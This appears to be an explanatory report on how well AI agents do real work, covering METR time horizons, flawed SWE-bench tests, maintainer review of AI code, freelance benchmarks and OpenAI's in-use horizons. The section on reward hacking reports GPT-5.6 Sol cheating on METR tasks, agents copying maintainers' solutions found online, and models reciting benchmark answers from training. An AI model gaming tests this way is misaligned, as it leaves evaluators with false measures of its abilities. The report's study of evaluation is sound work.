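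SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance software jobs from the website Upwork, for which clients paid more than $1 million in total. OpenAI found that the price of a job was not correlated with a model's success rate. Kwa would have expected higher-priced jobs to generally take engineers more hours, and longer jobs to be harder for the model. He writes that he still doesn't know why models didn't do worse on the higher-priced jobs.

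Price may be a poor guide to hours. A client with an urgent problem or a large budget might pay more for a short job, and a freelancer who needs work might accept less for a long one. In that case, we could learn little about time horizons from the result. Alternatively, length may matter less for real freelance jobs than for METR's tasks. METR can calculate a time horizon only because success falls as tasks get longer. If a model succeeded on 40% of short jobs and 40% of long ones, its success rate would not cross 50% at any length. Timing people on a sample of the SWE-Lancer jobs would help decide between these explanations.

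### METR's tests of judgement

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure some of the work that programs can't easily grade. They included tasks that depend on judgement and would matter for automating AI research.

In one of these, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers, whose own job is designing evaluations, scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, they considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But the article also reports that METR rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

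These two results seem to conflict, but they could both be true if METR's standard for a passing grade is lower than its staff's standard for a useful evaluation. In that case, models improved noticeably in a year but still hadn't produced a design that METR wanted. The wording of the grades is clearer evidence that the models improved than that they could take over this part of a researcher's job.

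In another of METR's tests, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A program can't check directly whether a philosophical argument is good, so this kind of test has to compare models' scores with human judgements. Todd describes a similar benchmark, LMCA, from the non-profit Redwood Research. It contains more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, and Redwood compares the scores that models give them with experts' scores. Models have improved steadily over the past three years, and Todd calculates that they will match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues.

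LMCA measures judgement by treating the experts' scores as the standard. That is reasonable, but it tests whether a model can evaluate an argument that somebody else has written. A researcher also has to come up with the argument, notice that it matters and decide how much time to spend on it. METR's evaluation-design task is closer to this work because the model has to produce something new, but it is harder to score.

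Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. METR's grades suggest that models are getting better at designing evaluations, but a grade such as "borderline above the bar" can't be converted into hours. To calculate a time horizon for judgement, METR would need many such tasks of different lengths, human times for each one, and experts who agreed on which results should pass. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

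## Does passing an automatic test mean the work can be used?

Software suits automatic scoring better than almost any other field because programmers already write automated tests for their code. But code can pass every test and still not be ready to use.

A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test for a function that sorts names might supply three names out of order and check that they come back in alphabetical order. It would catch a function that sorts wrongly, but not one that is undocumented, that nobody else can follow, or that duplicates a function the project already had. These defects may do no harm at first, but they slow down anyone who later has to change the code.

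SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software faults, is built on tests like these. The model gets the text of an issue that a project has already fixed and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. A program then runs tests that the old code fails and regression tests, which check that everything else still works. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model never sees the tests and has to pass all of them. To make the Verified version in 2024, OpenAI had engineers check 1,699 problems and kept 500 that the engineers considered fair.

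In a real project, a programmer submits a fix as a pull request, which is a set of proposed edits. A maintainer reads it and either merges it into the project or asks for changes. This is holistic review, in which a person judges whether the whole result could be used as it stands. METR has twice compared holistic review with automatic scoring, and holistic review gave much lower scores both times.

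### METR's review of 15 submissions

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of 8 million lines, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool of 100,000 lines. Maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. METR prepared the software needed for each issue and checked that the issues were clear and required no private knowledge.

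The agent passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). That is roughly the rate one would expect from the model's time horizon of about an hour on METR's own suite, so these tasks don't seem to have been unusually hard. METR then picked one attempt per task at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none could be merged as it stood.

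One task was to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting characters, such as some emoji, that a computer stores in several pieces. The maintainers had written 26 tests, which covered empty text, emoji with different skin tones, and Hindi and Chinese characters. The agent's function passed them and did the same job as the maintainers' version. But it was longer, included needless checks, and used new code to count characters when the library already had a function for that. The agent also wrote too few tests, didn't document its work to the project's standard, and broke the project's formatting rules. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

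These defects were common across the 15 submissions:

| Problem | Of the 11 that failed the tests | Of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting or type declarations | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

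Every submission had at least three of these problems. Except for errors in the main function, the problems were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed. However, only four submissions passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points in that group's figures.

METR estimated that the submissions would take an average of 42 minutes each to repair. The average for those that passed the tests was 26 minutes, about a third of the time maintainers took to do a whole task. These averages imply about 48 minutes for the submissions that failed, so those that passed needed a little over half as much estimated repair time. In some cases a failing submission needed less work than a passing one. One agent's fix for the hypothesis library failed two tests because it ignored rules that users had set, and METR estimated that the repair would take 20 minutes. A correct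 function for stdlib-js needed 30 minutes because it had missing tests, poor documentation and formatting errors.

The study was small. If 18% of such submissions were fit to merge, METR would have found none in a sample of 15 about one time in twenty. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and very high standards, unlike many company projects. METR used a basic agent and spent only a few hours improving its instructions. The repair times are rough, because METR estimated them by comparing each submission with the human fix, without asking the original authors. On the other hand, METR chose only issues whose fixes came with good tests, and these may have been more clearly defined than most.

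### Would the maintainers accept it?

METR ran a larger comparison in March 2026, this time with maintainers as the reviewers. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI submissions, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench's tests (METR, 2026). The AI submissions came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the reviewers where any submission came from.

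The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, partly as a matter of taste, since they rated about 85% of all the human fixes as at least four-fifths of the way to being ready. METR therefore scored the models relative to the human rate. If maintainers would accept a model's fixes for 34% of the issues, its score was 50%, because 34 is half of 68.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI submissions that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

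Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke different parts of the code or didn't solve the problem, despite passing the tests. The mix of problems changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected many of the additional passes for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

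METR also converted the results into time horizons, using SWE-bench's estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when scored by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers. GPT-5's fell from 39 minutes to 2. METR is confident that automatic scoring greatly overstated these time horizons, but the exact figures are uncertain. SWE-bench's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate beyond its data. Maintainers also rejected some of the human fixes, and METR doesn't describe correcting for that here, so the lower figures may be too low.

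For these reasons, dividing the time horizons on METR's main chart by six or seven would be a mistake. A given rejection rate doesn't shorten every time horizon by the same factor. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, acceptance could never rise above 50%, however easy the task, and the model would have no meaningful 50% time horizon. How much the time horizon falls depends on whether maintainers reject long fixes more often than short ones, and the study has too few long fixes to settle that.

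The study also does not establish that usable work is improving more slowly than test scores. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but the difference was only weakly significant. When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to about 4 points, well within the margin of error. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

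### Reward hacking, contamination and faulty tests

A test score can also be inaccurate, for example because of reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the task. An extreme case is GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted its cheating. METR (2026) detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent.

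When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left on several of the most informative long tasks, and the confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours. Other benchmarks and the longer trend led METR to think that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading models. METR also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different time horizons for the same model partly because they phrased the tasks differently.

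Looking things up is a normal part of programming, so some cheating is hard to define. In the August 2025 study, the agent had internet access and in several cases found the maintainers' solution online, and METR excluded those attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a similar rule for a newer benchmark: a run scores zero if the graders flag it for consulting a source that contains the solution.

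A model can also pass a test because it saw the answer in training, which is called contamination. SWE-bench is especially exposed to contamination because its problems and solutions are public. OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems in SWE-bench Verified. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code.

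OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called *edit_only*, but the problem description didn't. The model's reasoning included the detail that this setting had been added to the software around version 4.1. An engineer who knew the software's history might also have remembered that, but remembering it is little evidence that the model could fix a fault nobody had fixed before.

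The same problem has a faulty test, which would reject a good fix that lacked that setting. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the description left open. In one problem, a program had to read type information, but the tests rejected any solution without a function named *get_annotation*.

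OpenAI chose these problems because a model had trouble with them, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if all the other problems were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 84%, barely above the best score at the time, 80.9%. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

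OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass, a fault that human reviewers found in 9.4% of the tasks. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

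These errors partly offset each other in an average score, because strict tests lower it while cheating, contamination and weak tests raise it. METR found similar faults in its own tasks when it revised them in January 2026.

### Could agents fix the defects if someone pointed them out?

METR doesn't claim that models can't write code that maintainers would accept. Programmers usually get comments on a pull request and revise it, whereas the models in both METR studies had only one attempt. The human fixes in the March 2026 study had already been through review once, so the comparison put the models at a disadvantage. Many of the defects also look easy to correct. An agent that left out the documentation could probably add it when asked.

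METR also considers whether standards for documentation and formatting might matter less once AI agents maintain most code. It thinks this is somewhat unlikely, because these standards help keep large projects manageable. But a company might reasonably relax them for a small internal tool.

Better instructions alone don't seem to be enough. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to write its 150 tasks. Models receive each project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and a solution scores zero if it fails any requirement a maintainer would consider essential. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. More capable models have been released since, so the best scores are probably higher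 now.

One FrontierCode task is to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The user would see the same text, but if somebody later changed the new function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would go there. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but a human reviewer could explain the problem in a sentence, so a zero on this task doesn't mean the work was worthless.

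Maintainers merge plenty of AI-written code. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had merged 73.5% of the pull requests it studied, all of which reorganised existing code. This is good evidence against the idea that AI code is rarely usable. However, the developers had chosen which jobs to give to an agent, and could have revised its code before or after submitting it. Many of the merged changes also introduced new warnings from a code-quality checker, often while removing old ones.

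A merge doesn't prove that the code works as promised, either. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied AI-written changes meant to make software faster, and tested 30 that projects had merged. Eighteen delivered what they promised, three fell short, and nine made no significant improvement or made things worse. Maintainers' decisions also depend partly on trust. Projects accepted 70% of changes from agents with a good record there, compared with 31% to 37% from agents without one.

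Some reviewers are also warier of code because AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers whether, once a change had passed its automatic checks, they would accept it without asking for more explanation. For changes that reorganise code, 146 respondents were less willing to do so if AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. METR reduced this bias by not telling its maintainers who wrote each submission, though they may sometimes have guessed.

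An agent responding to feedback can break one thing while correcting another. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) tests agents over several rounds of requests on the same project and checks that earlier features still work. Most agents scored 22 to 40 percentage points higher when each round started from a correct version of the code than when they had to build on their own earlier code. The strongest agents seldom missed the early requirements, but more often failed when making corrections or broke something that had worked before.

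Users make extra requests when an agent's work falls short, but also when they change their minds. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) therefore separates requests for something new from feedback needed to finish what the user had already asked for. Only that feedback should count when judging how much work an agent has taken over. If a maintainer has to find two mistakes and send the code back twice, the agent may end up with a pull request that the project can merge, but the maintainer has done some of the work.

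## How do AI agents do on whole paid projects?

Much of what people do for pay on a computer isn't coding, and even a merged pull request is usually one step in a larger job. Two benchmarks from 2025 cover a wider range of work, and in both, people compare the AI's result with a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that freelancers had already done. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI, uses tasks that experienced professionals wrote from their own jobs. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against the professionals on GDPval, but it completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

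### How the Remote Labor Index works

The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, advertised for freelancers on Upwork in more than 40 categories of work. They hired 358 and bought samples of past projects from them, at an average of $41 each. After adding a few projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240. Each has a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that AI companies can't train on them.

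The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large jobs raise the means to 28.9 hours and $633, and the longest took 450 hours. Freelancers reported these figures themselves. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. One client wanted five short animations to advertise a pair of earbuds, and another wanted a web game in which players merge falling objects.

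Mazeika and colleagues left out categories they could not test fairly, such as mobile apps, which evaluators can't open in a browser. They also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. That choice makes the index harder for AI than Upwork as a whole.

Three evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's. The AI's result passes if a majority judge that it satisfies the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. It may have small flaws if the freelancer's version has similar ones. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional, so they had evaluators judge the whole result, as METR did in its reviews of code.

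Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The rechecks are better evidence that the grading was reliable. The researchers went over every pass again, and two of them reviewed 50 random projects without finding one that evaluators had wrongly failed.

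### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were cheaper than average, and their combined value of $1,720 was 1.2% of the total for the set. So even within the index, the automation rate isn't a share of the money clients paid.

The next large rise came in July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026) gives 16.1% for the same result in *Import AI 464*. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 41.3%, according to the results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

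| Model | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The rise came partly from better models and partly from giving agents more time, money and tools. In 2025 an AI result cost an average of $2.34 to produce, and some of the agents had a default limit of one hour. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The $150 limit is not far below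 the $200 a client paid for the median project, although the agent would have spent less than the limit on many projects.

The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is the largest in the table. Better vision may partly explain it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the new model's improvements, and many failures in the original study happened because agents couldn't check their own visual work.

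### Which failures persist?

The failures of 2025 were often crude. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of AI results, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8% (a result could have more than one problem). Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. The few successes were mainly in audio, images, writing and data work, such as two Halloween advertisements and an interactive map of happiness scores.

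By July 2026 the work looked much better, but professionals would still have noticed problems. One brief asked for a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design was far better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. None of the three Fable 5 results that the Center for AI Safety showed as examples would have passed.

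Failures like the fake bathroom picture are also hard for AI to detect. The Center built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, where its pass rate matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%. But it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the 6.3% that human evaluators passed, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

Crude errors seem to have become even rarer since then. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, thinks it is often as good as a human expert. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that important gaps remain in many tasks, but that they are harder to describe because they no longer involve simple errors or made-up facts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none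 met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's work is mostly research, so the remaining problems aren't limited to design.

### How GDPval works

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI chose occupations from the US economy instead of taking projects from a marketplace. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and chose the mainly digital occupations in each that earn the most in total wages. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and other experts reviewed each task at least three times. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the task writer's own finished work, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document.

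The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, with a median length of five hours. Experts in the same occupation rank the AI's work and the human's without being told which is which, and this takes them over an hour on average. They could sometimes guess, because Grok's name occasionally appeared in its work.

The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a win rate of 12.5%. These scores are now more than a year old and are a poor guide to today's models. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it released GPT-6 Astra in 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026). Its *GPT-6 Astra* page instead reports other tests of office work, including AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam.

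Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to the way OpenAI chose the occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they argue that a benchmark for the best models should focus on fields where they will matter most, such as chip design, because many ordinary tasks don't justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2. That focus makes sense for tracking the best models, but estimating how much human work AI could take over requires including the ordinary tasks too. The price is also a reason to expect that companies won't automate everything a model can do.

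### Why did GPT-5 do so much better on GDPval?

Project length is probably not the main reason GPT-5 failed almost all of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The median project there is a little over twice as long as the median GDPval task, and on GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But within the Remote Labor Index, short projects are no easier for AI than long ones.

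The kind of work matters more. GDPval includes some video, audio and design files, but many of its tasks end in a document, and at least three-quarters need no more than one file, while a project in the Remote Labor Index can require many. The bathroom client wanted three designs with at least three views of each, material boards, the 3D files, six furniture layouts and several technical plans. An agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each of ten such parts right would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

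GDPval's requests are also unusually helpful. They can specify where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing such details, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what it needed. The Remote Labor Index's briefs also contain everything necessary, but they stay close to the wording of the original clients, who were not writing for a test.

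GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also define success differently, and GDPval's standard is easier to meet in some ways but harder in others. GDPval's experts choose the better of two pieces of work, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time, so a model can win some close comparisons by luck. Remote Labor Index evaluators fail a project for a single flaw that makes it unusable. But on GDPval, usable work counts as a loss if it is weaker than the expert's. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. They rated most of the rest acceptable, and in 23% of the ratings they preferred GPT-5's version.

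### Comparing the hours with METR's

Both benchmarks record how long the work took a person, so their scores can be compared with what time horizons predict. METR's published figures for GPT-5 (2 hours 17 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) give a predicted success rate for a task of any length. The table compares the predicted rate at each benchmark's median task length with the actual score. The Center for AI Safety reports the score for Claude Opus 4.6.

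| Model and benchmark | Median human time | Success predicted by METR's curve | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GDPval | 5 hours | 35% | 39% |
| GPT-5, Remote Labor Index | 11.5 hours | 21% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Remote Labor Index | 11.5 hours | 51% | 4.2% |

The match on GDPval is partly a coincidence, because METR's tasks have a fixed pass mark while GDPval's experts compare two pieces of work. The mismatch on the Remote Labor Index is too large to explain by a difference in scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, slightly longer than the median project, but it failed about 96% of the projects. Its time horizon therefore did not mean that it could do 12 hours of freelance work.

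The two benchmarks contain different kinds of work, so this doesn't show that METR's figure was wrong for software. Their hours don't mean quite the same thing either, because METR mostly times people who are new to a task, while freelancers reported their own hours on jobs in their speciality. We also can't divide one score by the other to convert software hours into design hours.

The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from the index but couldn't. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, so there is no length at which they fall to 50%. The puzzling SWE-Lancer result may be another case of this.

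Length could still matter within each kind of work. The Center mentions that transcribing music is quick for a professional but beyond current models, while models can finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. If many short projects are like the transcription and many long ones are like the art and coding, the overall line could be flat even if longer coding projects are harder for models than shorter ones. The data are also limited. Fable 5's 15.8% is 38 successes across many fields, and 16% of the projects have no recorded human time.

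### What a freelancer does besides the project

Before any of these projects starts, a client has to choose a freelancer and agree on a price with them. The freelancers in the study had done 89 earlier jobs on average, which gave new clients some reason to trust them. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI agent could get hired for the work.

Neither study tests whether an agent can clarify what the client wants. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires contact with clients or a team, and told agents not to ask questions. When a project lacked information, the researchers got it from the freelancer, so they had already done some of the clarifying. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that depend on communication, confidential personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

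Agents also get no feedback from the client. This probably makes them look worse than they would in practice, where a client who disliked the prongs on the ring could ask for different ones. The automation rate counts all of the 59% of projects that Fable 5.2 failed equally, although some may need only a comment or two and others may need a professional to start again.

Mistakes have no consequences for the agent in either test. The experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses on GDPval rated about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. These count the same as any other loss in the win rate. At work, someone has to take responsibility for such mistakes, which is one reason a job can remain after AI can do many of its tasks.

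Clients would also have to check which results are good. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project, but they could compare it with a professional's finished version, which a client who had hired an AI agent instead of a freelancer would not have.

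## How long are the tasks that agents finish inside AI companies?

AI companies use their own models every day for work that was not designed as a test. A researcher's request can be hurried or incomplete, and the code can change while the agent is working on it. These companies' records therefore cover some of what benchmarks leave out. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how far AI has automated AI research in practice, and they propose other measures to track it.

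An in-use horizon is a time horizon estimated from tasks that people gave agents at work. At OpenAI it was roughly two hours in October 2026, meaning that agents working without help finished about half of the tasks that would take a person that long. That is much shorter than recent benchmark results suggest, though the size of the gap is hard to determine.

### How to estimate an in-use horizon

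METR's method requires knowing how long each task takes a person and whether the agent succeeded. Neither is easy to get from a company's records. Nobody timed a person on the task, because the employee gave it to an agent instead, and there is usually no program to grade the result. Someone has to estimate both from the request and from what happened afterwards. The rest of the method, including the fitted curve, works as it does for a benchmark.

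OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines researchers' sessions with coding agents and judges which tasks succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a human would take. It leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and it doesn't plot a success rate based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out the uncertain cases could distort the success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, and the classifier labels 20 as uncertain and 37 of the other 80 as successes. The success rate without the uncertain tasks is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37%, if they all failed, to 57%, if they all succeeded.

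An AI judge may also be too generous. The Center for AI Safety's judge passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human evaluators did. OpenAI's classifier is used for a different task and may be more accurate, since it can look for signs that the code ran or that the researcher later used it. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary and says measures of success are complex to develop and validate.

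Researchers also have to decide whether to count tasks that the agent finished with help. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Excluding such tasks is reasonable when estimating how much work an agent can take over, but an intervention might be anything from one sentence to an afternoon of debugging.

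### OpenAI's figures for March and October

In November, OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI used an updated method to compare March and October, so these figures don't continue the September series. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the same success rates.

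| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% in-use horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% in-use horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last two rows are rough estimates calculated from the first two using METR's formula and the success rates. The calculation assumes that every task in a band has the band's geometric midpoint length, 2.8 hours for the first band and 5.7 hours for the second.

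The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is only slightly slower than the 131-day doubling time METR reported in January for its own chart. The 80% horizon hardly changed because, in these figures, the agents improved most on the longer tasks. This flattened the curve of success rate against task length, so tasks now have to be shorter, relative to the 50% horizon, for agents to reach 80% success.

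The 80% figures are much less reliable than the 50% ones because they extrapolate the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on tasks of two to four hours had been 44% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be about 9 minutes. If it had been 48%, the horizon would be about 26 minutes. With the same changes, the 50% horizon would stay between 1.8 and 2.6 hours.

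These horizons are shorter than another OpenAI announcement might suggest. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents were completing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. Both statements can be true, because the intern works under direction on well-defined tasks, and it may still fail at most tasks that take a few days. But an employer who heard that OpenAI had an AI intern capable of several days' work would probably expect it to complete a day's work more than a third of the time.

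OpenAI also reports how long its agents run, a figure that is even easier to mistake for human labour. According to The Rundown AI, they run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. That is about 46 hours, often with several agents running at once, and it includes time spent on failed attempts.

### Do the success rates reflect better agents or easier tasks?

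Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The rate was 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. The other 75% includes any tasks that an agent completed after a researcher stepped in. Udinmwen (2026), in a TechRadar article on the November report, therefore overstates the result by describing agents as failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks.

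With a difference this large, the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If a company delegates only these two kinds of work and monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks, the overall success rate is 36%. If its researchers learn what agents are good at and raise monitoring to 50% of the tasks, the rate rises to 52% with the same model.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In January, researchers used coding agents mainly to write code for research and infrastructure. By August they were using them more for everything, but the September report notes particular growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, the work on which agents later did so well. OpenAI measured use by the amount of text the agents produced, not the number of tasks. The company's priorities were also changing. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment research rose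 77% from January to September, as OpenAI hired more people for it and moved other staff into it.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from March to October doesn't measure improvement in capability alone. Comparing tasks of similar length only partly solves this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. As agents improve, people trust them with harder work, and OpenAI says that its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. If every researcher chose tasks that the current agent had an even chance of completing, the success rate would stay at 50% however good the agents became. Sorting tasks by length would account for the move to longer tasks, but not for a move to harder tasks of the same length. To separate improvement in the agents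 from changes in the tasks, OpenAI could give its current agents a sample of the tasks from March, although its code would now contain the answers to many of them.

Researchers choose which parts of their job to delegate to agents. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce is high-level planning, and researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", meaning careless AI-generated work. If people keep the tasks they expect an agent to get wrong, an in-use horizon will make agents look better than they would on a random sample of the same people's work.

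Agents seem to have replaced human work at OpenAI that probably consisted mostly of short questions, which would fall near the bottom of a time-horizon chart. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments noticed attendance falling during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal technical-help channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that made up for the decline.

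### Google's and Anthropic's measures

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some components of AI research and development, but it finds no significant acceleration of the whole process. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and AI made the other 12% on its own.

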